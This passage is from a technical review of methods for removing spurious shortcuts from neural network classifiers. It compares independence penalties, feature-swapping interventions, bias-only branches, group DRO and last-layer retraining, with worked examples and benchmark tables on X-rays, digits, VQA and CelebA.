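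Distance correlation did little for the X-rays without rebalancing, which fits the conflict that Funke and colleagues describe. Mutual information succeeded without rebalancing, but the same conflict applies to it, so it cannot have reached exact independence. On digits, z₁ predicted the label with 90% accuracy and z₂ predicted stroke thickness with 100%. If the 90% holds for both thin and thick digits, the two predictions agree in about 86% of the training images, so z₁ and z₂ were strongly dependent. Part of the mutual information method's advantage may come from longer training, since it made 132 passes through the X-ray data, compared with 19 for distance correlation.

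Rebalancing also shortened training for most of the penalties. On X-rays, distance correlation with rebalancing converged in 3 minutes, faster than ordinary training, while mutual information with rebalancing took 23 minutes.

### What the task part still reveals

Müller and Berens also tested for leakage with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts Z for an image from the 30 images with the most similar z₁. For the adversarial network, the classifier used the whole representation instead of z₁. The test data were balanced, so 50% accuracy means no detectable leakage.

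| Method | Digits | X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 85% | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 84% | 67% | 80% |
| Adversarial | 59% | 69% | 76% |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 55% | 61% | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 64% | 76% | 77% |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| Mutual information | 48% | 52% | 53% |
| Mutual information, rebalanced | 52% | 50% | 54% |
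| Maximum mean discrepancy | 72% | 82% | 88% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, rebalanced | 98% | 60% | 96% |

Here the penalties made a large difference that was not visible in the AUCs. After rebalancing alone, the attacker could still identify stroke thickness 84% of the time, even though the AUC on inverted digits was 0.97. The network had kept Z in z₁ but learned not to use it. For accuracy on shifted data, rebalancing alone was nearly as good as the best split network on two of the three datasets. It did not remove Z from the part that predicts the label, though mutual information and rebalanced distance correlation came close to doing so.

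The adversarial networks leaked less than ordinary ones but more than the best split networks. This fits the experiments on tweets, where a new attacker recovered attributes that the adversary had missed.

### Why the discrepancy penalty may have failed

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) leaked the most, and with rebalancing it leaked more on digits and eye scans than ordinary training. Müller and Berens suggest that it may be sensitive to how the features are distributed. Their formula points to a more basic problem:

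D = average k(z₁, z₁′) + average k(z₂, z₂′) − 2 × average k(z₁, z₂)

Here k measures similarity, and a prime marks a vector from another image. The expression compares the distributions of z₁ and z₂, which does not test whether they are dependent. Two vectors can have the same distribution whether they are independent or identical.

In the 1,000-image example, let each vector be a single number that is 1 or −1. In a perfect split, z₁ encodes the diagnosis and z₂ encodes the drain, while in the worst case both encode the drain. In both cases, each number is 1 in half of the images, so the two distributions match and the penalty is essentially zero. In a finite batch, the penalty is even slightly lower for exact copies than for independent vectors with the same distribution, because the last term includes each vector's similarity to its own copy.

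If the code follows the published formula, this may explain the leakage. It would also explain why the attacker predicted drusen from z₂ with 80% accuracy on the rebalanced eye scans with the penalty, compared with 54% after rebalancing alone. The X-ray results fit less well, since leakage there was lower with the penalty (60%) than with rebalancing alone (67%).

The poor results are therefore weak evidence about MMD as a measure of dependence. Veitch and colleagues use MMD correctly in their independence penalties, which compare predictions between groups with different values of Z. To measure dependence between two vectors, MMD should compare real pairs with shuffled pairs. *Hypothesis testing using pairwise distances and associated kernels (with Appendix)* (2012) shows that this comparison gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a known measure of dependence, and proves that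 the criterion is closely related to distance covariance. A penalty corrected in this way might perform much like distance correlation.

### Stronger and weaker associations

Müller and Berens then varied the share of training images with Z = 1 that also had Y = 1, and tested each network on the same inverted set. On digits, no method improved much on ordinary training until this share exceeded 85%. At 95%, most methods raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.10. At 98%, rebalancing, mutual information and rebalanced distance correlation raised it by 0.25 to 0.30, while distance correlation without rebalancing raised it by only about 0.10.

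On eye scans, the gains appeared around 90% and reached 0.40 to 0.50 at 98%. Adversarial training was competitive at 95% but not at 98%. On X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. Adversarial training got worse above 90% without rebalancing, but stayed stable up to 98% with it.

The main comparison at 95% therefore shows the methods where they matter most. Müller and Berens defend this choice by citing a widely used collection of COVID-19 chest X-rays in which almost all positive images came from a single source. Networks trained on it learned to recognise the source from text markers and image borders. When associations are weaker, a penalty may bring little benefit for the extra work it requires.

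### Larger representations and unknown shortcuts

The small representations probably made the task easier. For the medical images, Müller and Berens used ResNet-18, whose final layer normally turns 512 numbers per image into class scores. They replaced that layer with one that outputs four numbers. With rebalanced distance correlation, z₁ collapsed onto a line, so it effectively held one number. There are few ways to encode Z undetected in so little space, and a nearest-neighbour attacker works well there. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, distance correlation is harder to estimate from a batch, and a simple attacker may miss more. The networks also started from random weights, so the results may not carry over to large pretrained encoders, which already represent many attributes before the split.

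Each dataset also had one known nuisance attribute with two values, recorded for every training image. A hospital's X-rays may contain several shortcuts that nobody has recorded, and the penalty does not apply to those. z₁ can keep an unrecorded marker that is not associated with z₂, and a network that loses one shortcut may rely on another.

Xu and colleagues measured this effect for recolouring in a simulation with three nuisance attributes. When each attribute matched the event perfectly in training, varying one or two of them did not help. The error was 0.160 with none varied, 0.171 with one and 0.201 with two. Varying all three reduced it to 0.0001. When each attribute predicted the event only 80% of the time, varying just one reduced the error from 0.0040 to 0.0005.

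## Intervening on features inside the network

Once a representation has two parts, training can change one part and leave the other alone. This serves the same purpose as editing the input but needs no human editor or image generator. As before, z₁ is meant to hold the core feature and z₂ the spurious one. Most papers call them causal and non-causal features.

### Replacing the spurious part

The simplest operation keeps an example's z₁, replaces its z₂, and requires the classifier to predict the original label:

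L_swap = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(z₁(xᵢ), z₂(xⱼ)), yᵢ)

Here xⱼ is another, randomly chosen example. Some methods use random noise instead of z₂(xⱼ).

Suppose patient A has a collapsed lung and a drain, and patient B has neither. If each part of the representation is a single number, A might be (1, 1) and B (−1, −1). The classifier gives each number a weight of 1, adds them, and applies the logistic function to the sum.

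| Input to the classifier | Label | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.127 |
| B (−1, −1) | 0 | −2 | 0.127 |
| A's lung, B's drain status (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0.693 |
| B's lung, A's drain status (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

The original examples push both weights up equally, while the swapped examples push the weight on z₁ up and the weight on z₂ down. With both losses and a learning rate of 0.5, one step changes the weights to 1.31 and 0.81.

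Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced this swap in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* to make the rare cases more varied. In the 1,000-image example, a random partner has a drain half the time regardless of the diagnosis, so the swapped examples are balanced. Rebalancing also produces balanced examples, but it takes all the mismatched ones from the same 50 images, while swapping can combine any of the 1,000 lungs with either drain status.

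To show that variety matters, Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks on coloured digits and on photographs with added textures such as frost. Each class usually had its own colour or texture. They varied how many exceptions the dataset contained and how often exceptions appeared in training batches.

| Exceptions in the dataset | Exceptions in each batch | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, photographs |
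|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 83.8% | 47.0% |
| 5% | 1% | 78.0% | 36.7% |
| 1% | 50% | 67.2% | 33.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 49.9% | 24.0% |

Showing many different exceptions rarely worked better than showing a few of them often.

The method needs no labels for Z because it assumes that spurious features are easier to learn than core ones. Two encoders produce z₁ and z₂, and each encoder has its own classifier. Both classifiers take both vectors as input, but each classifier's loss updates only its own encoder. The z₂ classifier uses generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability of the true label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is p^q times that of ordinary cross-entropy, which gives more weight to examples the classifier already gets right, so the classifier concentrates on the easy feature.

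The z₁ classifier instead concentrates on examples that the z₂ classifier gets wrong. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the two classifiers' cross-entropies, each example gets the weight

W = ℓ₂/(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)

Suppose the z₁ classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.5. The weight is 0.07 if the z₂ classifier gives that label 0.95, as for a typical image, and 0.77 if it gives 0.1, as for an exception. Swapping starts only after some training, because vectors that still mix the two features would act as noise. If the core feature is the easier one to learn, z₁ and z₂ can end up encoding the wrong features. *BiaSwap* (2021) also uses a deliberately biased classifier to find the exceptions, but generates swapped images instead of swapping features.

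Later systems apply the idea to several kinds of input at once. *Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMIB, a model that predicts sentiment, humour and sarcasm from people's words, voices and gestures. CaMIB uses a learned mask to divide the representation into z₁ and z₂, then adds each example's z₁ to the z₂ of other examples. On a set of video clips labelled for sentiment, it beat a competing model by 2.1 percentage points on the usual test data and by 3.3 on a version with a shifted distribution.

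*Counterfactual Reasoning for Fine-Grained Evidence Disentanglement in VideoQA* (Du, Krim and colleagues, 2026) describes CREDiT, a system that answers questions about videos. A mask selects the patches of each frame that should matter for the question, and a pretrained model with fixed weights answers from them. During training, CREDiT replaces the other patches once with noise and once with another video's features, and a loss penalizes wrong answers in either case. Adding this loss raised accuracy on questions about sports videos from 36.4% to 52.6%.

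### Removing the core part

The opposite operation removes z₁ and requires the prediction from z₂ to be uninformative. With K classes, CaMIB uses the loss

L_unif = average KL(p(y | z₂) ‖ uniform) = log K − average H(p(y | z₂))

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The loss is zero only if every class has probability 1/K.

A question about a video already narrows down the possible answers, so a uniform target does not suit it. CREDiT replaces z₁ with noise or another video's features and trains the model so that its prediction matches the one it makes from the question alone. Adding this loss raised accuracy on the sports questions from 52.6% to 55.7%.

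In CaMIB, removing the uniform loss hurt performance less than any other change tested. Jiang and colleagues explain that z₂ already contained little information about the label. But a shortcut predicts the label in the training data, so their explanation also suggests that z₂ contained little information about any shortcut.

### Subtracting the effect of a bias-only branch

A third operation is to train a separate branch on the spurious part alone, then subtract or suppress its effect. It comes from visual question answering, where a system answers questions about photographs. On an early dataset, a system that answers "tennis" to every sports question is right about 40% of the time, and one that answers "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" is right about 90% of the time.

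Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, give every possible answer three scores: q from the question alone, v from the image alone and k from both. Training minimises the cross-entropy of the combined score, and separately of q and v, so the question-only branch learns the shortcut. To answer a new question, the system picks the answer with the highest value of

F(q, v, k) − F(q, c, c)

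The second term estimates what the system would answer without the image, using a learned constant c in place of the missing scores. In causal terms, subtracting this term removes the direct effect of the question from the total effect of question and image. One version of F is log σ(q + v + k).

Suppose someone asks about the colour of the bananas in a photograph of green bananas, and c is zero.

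| Answer | q | v + k | F with image | F without image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 2 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Green | 0 | 1 | −0.31 | −0.69 | 0.38 |
| Tennis | −4 | −3 | −7.00 | −4.02 | −2.98 |

The ordinary score favours "yellow" and the difference favours "green".

Earlier methods dropped the question-only branch after training. Niu and colleagues argue that this also discards useful context, such as that a question about colour needs a colour as its answer. But their formula does not clearly preserve this context through q. Among answers with the same positive v + k, the subtraction gives a higher score to those with a lower q. In the example, "tennis" loses because the other branches also score it low.

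The method raised accuracy from 39.7% to 49.7% on VQA-CP v2, a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test data. Accuracy on ordinary data stayed about the same (63.5% before, 63.7% after). One method that drops the branch reached 52.0% on VQA-CP v2, but only 56.4% on ordinary data.

Liu, Zou and Hong (2026), in *CausalDisenSeg*, suppress the bias-only branch during training instead. Their system outlines brain tumours using up to four types of MRI scan, some of which may be missing. One encoder extracts the anatomy, and another summarises each scan's style, such as its contrast, in a short vector. The bias-only branch tries to outline the tumour from the style vectors, and two losses work against it:

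L_conf = average (p(y | z₂) − 1/K)²

L_dis = cosine similarity between the branch's output map and the tumour map from the anatomy encoder

The first pushes the branch's output towards a uniform distribution, and the second pushes its attention away from the tumour. After training, the system uses only the anatomy part.

Across all 15 combinations of available scans, the average Dice score (a measure of overlap with the true outline, where 100 is perfect) rose from 76.3 to 84.5. These two losses added only the last 2.3 points, and most of the gain came from earlier steps that separated anatomy from style and trained the anatomy part on the tumour's location. The best competing method scored 83.8.

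### Adding an artificial shortcut

*Benign Shortcut for Debiasing* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2023) adds a spurious part to the representation, so it doesn't have to find one. During training, the method attaches a vector encoding Z to each representation, such as all zeros for one gender and all ones for the other. The prediction head can then read Z from this vector, so extracting Z from the image does less to reduce the training loss. After training, the method uses the average of the two vectors for every image. It therefore needs Z labels only for the training images.

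The average vector is a cheap approximation to averaging the predictions over Z:

Σ_z P(Y | x, p_z)·P(z)

Here p_z is the vector for the value z.

On CelebA, the simple version worked for classifying blond hair but not attractiveness. The bias measure was the gap between men and women in how often the classifier predicted Y = 1 for images with the same label. For blond hair, the gap fell from 40.8 to 10.1 percentage points, and accuracy on balanced data rose from 78.8% to 91.5%. For attractiveness, the gap fell only from 26.2 to 24.1 points.

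To find out why, the team switched the attached vector and measured the change in the predicted probability. The probability changed by 0.26 for blond hair but only 0.01 for attractiveness, so the attractiveness classifier had barely used the vector and presumably still used gender cues in the image. An improved version trains the vectors and the prediction head so that the vector affects the prediction more. This reduced the gap for attractiveness to 5.2 points and raised accuracy from 76.7% to 80.5%.

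### Switching off features one at a time

Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, try to find the causal features by removing each one in turn. They fine-tune BERT with a penalty on the covariance between the features in its last layer, usually 128 of them. They then freeze these features and retrain the final classifier, comparing its prediction with the one it makes when a feature is set to zero.

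The aim is to favour features that are both necessary and sufficient for the correct label. A standard lower bound on the probability of this is

max(0, P(correct label with the feature) − P(correct label without it))

The published formula instead subtracts the probability of a *wrong* label without the feature. A feature with no effect on an always correct prediction would score 1 rather than 0. If the code uses this formula, it rewards something different from what the paper describes.

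Even the standard bound measures how much the classifier uses a feature, whether or not that feature causes the label. If a classifier relies on negation words, removing the negation feature changes its prediction, so the feature scores highly. The method's main protection against this is to give more weight to groups of examples that the first classifier got wrong.

The full method raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 75.2% on MNLI and from 57.4% to 70.7% on a set of toxic and harmless comments. In another test, a review's rating was associated with whether its style imitated Hemingway or Shakespeare. Worst-group accuracy there was 85.0% with ordinary training. Feature selection alone raised it to 85.8%, weighting alone to 85.7%, the covariance penalty alone to 86.6%, and all three together to 88.7%. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of about a point are weak evidence.

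### CausalCLIP

Liu, Qin and He (2025), in *CausalCLIP*, combine feature interventions with an adversary to detect AI-generated images. Detectors often learn traces specific to the generator in their training data, then fail on images from other generators. CausalCLIP works as follows:

1. **Factorisation.** A frozen CLIP encoder turns the image into a vector E. A small network computes a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, M = σ((MLP(E) + g)/τ). The random noise g lets training try different selections, and a low temperature τ pushes the values towards 0 or 1. The kept part is z₁ = M ⊙ E and the discarded part is z₂ = (1 − M) ⊙ E, where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate.
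2. **Mask penalties.** The loss λ₁‖M‖₁ + λ₂·HSIC(z₁, z₂) favours keeping few coordinates and discourages dependence between the parts. HSIC is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion.
3. **Adversary.** One classifier predicts from z₁ whether the image is real or generated. An adversary tries to predict the same label from z₂, and the mask learns to prevent this.
4. **Counterfactual step.** Training sets random coordinates of z₁ to zero and penalises the change in the prediction.

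The full loss is

L = L_cls − α·L_adv + L_mask + β·L_inv

where L_cls and L_adv are the cross-entropies of the classifier and the adversary, L_mask contains the mask penalties and L_inv is the loss from the counterfactual step.

The counterfactual step changes the kept features, not the suspected spurious ones. Like dropout, it therefore discourages reliance on any single coordinate, causal or not. The mask can also separate core from spurious features only if CLIP stores them in different coordinates. If the coordinates were sums and differences of a core and a spurious feature, no mask could separate the two.

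Liu, Qin and He trained the detector on images from a single generator and tested it on 15 sources. The table shows average accuracy on sources of a different type from the training generator. GANs (generative adversarial networks) are an older type of generator than diffusion models.

| Training generator | Test sources | CausalCLIP | VIB-Net | NPR | UnivFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 8, mostly GANs | 90.0% | 83.1% | 66.8% | 60.4% |
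| ProGAN | 7 diffusion models | 80.9% | 72.3% | 76.2% | 67.0% |

CausalCLIP builds on UnivFD, which combines CLIP features with a simple classifier. For the second row, the paper reports an improvement of 8.57 percentage points over VIB-Net, but the lead over NPR, the best competitor in that row, is 4.7 points. After training on ProGAN, CausalCLIP did worse than NPR on images from Midjourney (66.0% compared with 77.8%).

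In the ablation, accuracy on all 15 sources after training on Stable Diffusion was 65.4% for UnivFD, 79.4% with factorisation alone, 70.7% with masking alone and 90.5% with both. (The paper's text gives the last figure as 89.6%, but 90.5% matches its main results.) Factorisation and masking work better together than alone, but the ablation does not separate the effects of the independence penalty, the adversary and the counterfactual step.

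The results do not show that the features the mask kept are causal. When training includes only one generator, traces specific to it predict the label "generated" as reliably as traces that all generators share, so the labels cannot be used to tell the two apart. The same was true of the coloured shapes, whose colour always matched their arrangement. The mask may still have favoured features that happen to transfer well.

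### Two adversaries with different effects

Earlier methods used a nuisance adversary, which predicts Z from the kept features, to discourage the encoder from keeping the shortcut. CausalCLIP instead discourages the mask from discarding useful evidence, using a label adversary that predicts Y from the discarded features.

A label adversary can therefore work against removing a shortcut. In the 1,000-image example, suppose the representation has one coordinate for the lung, which gives the right diagnosis 90% of the time, and one for the drain. A mask keeps or discards each coordinate for all images. The table shows the lowest possible losses for the classifier and the adversary, and the difference between them, which the mask minimises when α = 1.

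| Coordinates kept | Classifier's loss | Adversary's loss | Difference | Difference on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.37 |
| Drain | 0.20 | 0.33 | −0.13 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0.69 | −0.57 | −0.37 |

On the original data, the best mask keeps both coordinates. A sparsity penalty above about 0.45 per coordinate would make it better to keep only the drain. The independence penalty cannot make the lung preferable to the drain, because it is the same whichever coordinate the mask keeps. On balanced data, even a small sparsity penalty makes it best to keep only the lung. A label adversary can therefore help isolate the core feature, but only if rebalancing has already removed the association.

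When the shortcut does predict the label, what happens to it depends on the encoder. CausalCLIP's encoder is frozen, so the mask can only move information in E between z₁ and z₂, not delete it. Hiding the shortcut from the adversary therefore means moving it into z₁, which the classifier uses. A trainable encoder can delete the shortcut from z₂, but the label loss still rewards keeping it in z₁. CaMIB and CREDiT create the same incentive with losses that make predictions from z₂ uninformative. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by training z₂ to predict the label well, as a shortcut should.

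Deletion can also remove useful information. In the comparison by Niu and colleagues, a method that trains an adversary to predict the answer from the question alone raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions in VQA-CP v2 from 42.3% to 65.5%, but lowered accuracy on questions that need neither a yes or no nor a number from 46.1% to 35.5%. These open questions depend most on context from the question.

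Training against a nuisance adversary has the right aim but does not always work. In experiments by Zhang, Sang and colleagues, it reduced the average gap on CelebA from 24.7 to 13.9 percentage points. On another set of portraits, with gender as the task and ethnicity as the nuisance attribute, it raised the gap from 15.7 to 27.9 points and lowered accuracy on balanced data from 88.5% to 74.2%.

### When a change to a feature matches a change in the world

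Replacing z₂ is a real intervention on the network's computation, and it shows exactly how the classifier responds to the new vector. It shows how the classifier would respond to a patient without a drain only if the split is right. Removing the drain from the image must leave the kept part unchanged,

z₁(X(z)) = z₁(X(z′))

and must change z₂ to something like its replacement.

We cannot check this with the swap loss. In the example with patients A and B, suppose z₁ holds the drain and z₂ the lung. The patients' vectors don't change, so the numbers in the table stay the same, but training now teaches the classifier to ignore the lung. If z₁ holds both features, swapping z₂ may have no effect, and the loss is then low even though the classifier still uses the drain.

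Replacement vectors can also be unrealistic. Random noise may not resemble any z₂ the encoder produces, so a classifier could learn to ignore the noise but not real spurious features. Swapping in real z₂ vectors reduces this problem, but some combinations of z₁ and z₂ may still never occur in practice.

### Evidence that the split is right

One kind of evidence is how well each part predicts the label alone. CREDiT answered 59.6% of the sports questions correctly from z₁ and 25.7% from z₂, but its training explicitly rewarded this difference. By this standard, a background that helps predict the answer would also belong in z₁.

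Visualisations have a similar weakness. In CausalDisenSeg, the style vectors form a separate cluster for each type of scan, which shows that z₂ contains style but not that z₁ is free of it. Heatmaps of the anatomy features highlight the tumour, but this is expected because the system was trained on the tumour's true outline. In CausalCLIP, a two-dimensional plot separates real from generated images across sources, which shows that the features are useful for detection but not that they are free of generator-specific traces. Training an attacker to identify the generator from z₁ would test for those traces more directly, but the paper includes no such test.

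Human annotations that CREDiT did not use in training provide better evidence. For one video dataset, people had marked the interval containing the evidence for each answer. On average, 41.4% of what CREDiT selected lay inside the marked interval, compared with 21.1% for random selection and 72.1% for people. CREDiT answered 70.4% of questions correctly, but only 27.9% both correctly and with suitable evidence, so about 60% of its correct answers lacked suitable evidence by this measure. Du and colleagues note that the marked intervals can include irrelevant frames, which makes it harder to judge a selection of small patches.

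Zhou and Zhu measured how much individual words influenced the classifier's prediction. In reviews of how a beer feels in the mouth, comments on its appearance or aroma were the spurious feature. Across 200 test reviews, the average influence of these comments was about 0.0016 after ordinary training and 0.0002 with their method. This is direct evidence that the classifier relied less on a known shortcut, but not that the features in its last layer correspond to separate causes.

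## Testing the result and comparing simpler remedies

After training, every remedy needs the same checks for all three aims: removing Z from the representation, stopping the classifier from using Z, and keeping accuracy stable when the data shift. A classifier can pass any one of these checks while the shortcut remains.

### Four tests in order

1. Measure accuracy on the original, balanced and inverted test sets. This measures stability under shift. A classifier that relies only on core features scores about the same on all three. If it does better on the inverted set than on the original one, the correction has probably gone too far, and the classifier now uses Z in reverse. A classifier can pass and still use Z if the resulting gains and losses cancel out, or if the shortcut takes a form that the test images lack, such as a thinner drain.

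2. Measure worst-group accuracy. This also measures stability, but averages cannot hide a weak group. It misses any shortcut that nobody has recorded, and small groups make it noisy. With 25 images and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 6 percentage points.

3. Change Z in each test input and count how often the prediction changes. This measures whether the classifier uses Z. A useful control is to run the editor without changing Z. A constant classifier passes this test, as does one that has learned to recognise traces of editing. Small changes in probability can also go unnoticed if they don't change the predicted label, so the average change in probability is worth reporting too.

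4. Freeze the encoder and train new attackers to recover Z, first on all examples and then within each label. This measures removal. The overall result includes whatever the diagnosis reveals about Z, while the within-label result does not. A weak attacker can miss Z, as a linear one does after linear erasure. Finding Z in the representation also doesn't show that the classifier uses it.

The analyst should not use the final test sets to choose training settings. Otherwise, the chosen classifier may look good only because its settings suit those particular images.

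### When the tests disagree

This table gives invented results for five classifiers in the 1,000-image example, tested on new images. The within-label attackers use balanced data, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Invented classifier | Original | Balanced | Inverted | Worst group | Predictions changed by editing the drain | Attacker, all images | Attacker, within label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
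| A: ordinary training | 96% | 79% | 62% | 55% | 41% | 99% | 95% |
| B: last layer retrained | 91% | 90% | 89% | 88% | 4% | 98% | 94% |
| C: drain erased | 72% | 71% | 70% | 68% | 5% | 70% | 52% |
| D: independence penalty | 85% | 85% | 85% | 84% | 24% | 88% | 80% |
| E: trained on edited images | 95% | 81% | 67% | 60% | 1% | 99% | 96% |

Classifier A fails every test except accuracy on the original data. Classifier B hardly uses the drain, although its encoder still represents the drain. B is therefore good enough for diagnosis, but not for uses where Z must not be recoverable from the representation.

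C hides the drain almost completely. The attacker scores 70% on all images because the diagnosis is associated with the drain. But C has also lost much of the information about the lung, so its stable accuracy is of little use.

D has the same accuracy on all three test sets, yet editing the drain changes almost a quarter of its predictions, because the edits correct about as many predictions as they make wrong. A patient whose diagnosis depends on the drain would not accept this, though it might satisfy a hospital that cares only about overall error rates.

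E's results contradict each other. Its scores on the original and inverted sets imply an accuracy of about 97% where Y and Z match and 65% where they do not. If the patients are otherwise comparable, adding or removing a real drain would have to change at least 32% of predictions, but editing a drain into or out of the images changed only 1%. E probably detects edited images and processes them differently, so the results on real images are more reliable.

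### Checking the counterfactuals themselves

The editing test depends on accurate edits, but for real data nobody knows exactly what an input would have looked like if the edited feature had been different. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by generating its own data. It defines a causal model for each of three tasks: detecting a disease from a forum post, screening job applicants, and predicting whether a nurse will experience violence at work. Each model has at least eight concepts, such as gender, education or a symptom, and equations that determine each concept from its causes and random noise. A language model, GPT-4o, then turns the concept values into text.

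To produce a counterfactual, they keep all the random noise from the original example, change one concept, and recompute every concept that depends on it. GPT-4o then writes the text again with the same invented author and narrative outline. It always picks the most likely next word, so random sampling adds no further differences. The result is a structural counterfactual that is exact with respect to the causal model that generated the data.

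The effect of the change on a classifier is

effect = f(counterfactual text) − f(original text)

where f gives a probability for each class. Toker and colleagues compared this known effect with the estimates of various explanation methods. Error distance measures how far an estimate is from the true effect, so lower is better. Order-faithfulness measures how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on a class's probability. Random ordering would score about 0.5. The table shows results for disease detection.

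| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, using an encoder trained on the task | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Matching, using predicted concept values | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Texts edited by a language model | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Erasure with LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching compares the classifier's prediction for the original text with its predictions for the three most similar existing texts that have the other value of the concept, without editing any text.

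Toker and colleagues used LEACE to erase a symptom from the classifier's representation and measured the change in its prediction. The resulting estimates ranked effects no better than chance, which is consistent with the earlier evidence against amnesic probing but does not show that LEACE fails to hide concepts. They ran LEACE only on this task, where erasing a symptom can stand for its absence. They also ran it only on models whose internal representations they could change, so its average covers fewer models than the other methods' averages.

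The poor result for edited texts is a reason for caution when using a language model to run the third test. Language-model edits had worked best on an earlier benchmark with counterfactuals written by people. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models imitate how people edit but don't reproduce how the data arose. The choice of prompt may also have made the edits look slightly worse. In a comparison on job applications, telling the language model to keep all other concepts fixed gave an order-faithfulness of 0.58, compared with 0.54 for the prompt used in the main experiments.

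Structural counterfactuals also measure a broader effect than the third test does. If gender affects education in the causal model, changing an applicant's gender can change their education too. A classifier that legitimately uses education would then appear sensitive to gender. To test for a shortcut, the analyst must decide which of these downstream changes the classifier should ignore.

### Training for the worst group

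Testing shows whether a shortcut remains, but not whether removing Z is worth the effort. Several simpler methods leave Z in the representation and aim only for stable accuracy. In group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), Sagawa and colleagues replaced the average training loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

Switching abruptly from one worst group to another makes training unstable, so their algorithm gives each group a weight that grows exponentially with its loss. Suppose two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.1 and 1.0. With a step size of 0.5, the weights grow by factors of e^0.05 and e^0.5, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.39 and 0.61. The network then trains on the weighted losses. Each pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training.

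Group DRO did little at first because the networks fitted even the rare training images, so the loss was close to zero in every group and barely higher in the worst one. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy only matched the 41.1% of ordinary training. A much stronger penalty on large weights prevented the network from memorising the rare images, and group DRO then reached 86.7%. The same penalty lowered ordinary training to 37.8%, because a network that can't fit every image fits the common groups at the expense of the rare ones. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

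Accuracy also drops more from training to testing for small groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. In the 1,000-image example, this adds 0.20·C for a group of 25 and 0.05·C for a group of 475. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

Sampling all groups equally came close to the best version of group DRO on images, with 88.0% against 91.4% on Waterbirds and 83.3% against 88.9% on CelebA. On MNLI, however, equal sampling reached only 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training (66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal sampling overemphasised one rare group at the expense of the others.

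### Retraining the last layer

Group DRO needs a label for Z on every training example. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, needed such labels only for a smaller set. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

1. Train a network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Take a set of examples that the network has not trained on, and subsample it so that every combination of Y and Z is equally common.
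3. Freeze the encoder, discard the last layer and train a new one on the balanced set.

The method works only if ordinary training has already learned the core feature. This was tested by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different associations between bird and background, then measuring their worst-group accuracy on normal images and on birds against plain grey.

| Training birds on their usual background | Normal images | Grey background |
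|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

With the background gone, all three networks recognised the birds about equally well. The biased networks had learned what the birds look like, but their last layers gave too much weight to the background. These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which probably helped.

Networks that started from random weights usually learned the core feature too. The exception was with images similar to Shah and colleagues', which stack a digit and a photograph of a vehicle. When the digit always matched the label, a new last layer could not recover the information in the photograph well.

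Kirichenko and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy on four benchmarks. One of them, CivilComments, contains toxic and harmless comments, and its spurious feature is the mention of a demographic group.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

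The trade-off was a drop in average accuracy, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. The method needs very little compute because its last step is just a logistic regression.

Retraining only the last layer has limits. ImageNet networks tend to recognise objects by texture instead of shape. On images where the two conflict, an ordinary network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with misleading textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. The last layer can also use only the features that reach it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard key attributes in their later layers. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by training the new classifier on features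 from all layers.

### When the rare cases are very rare

These benchmarks have at least dozens of examples of each rare combination, and often many more. Delzer and Bender tested methods with far fewer. They built datasets of 1,000 images in which Z matched the label 98% of the time in one or both classes, so each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. They also used a naturally biased set of 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, where a classifier can use the follicle's size as a shortcut to predict its stage of development.

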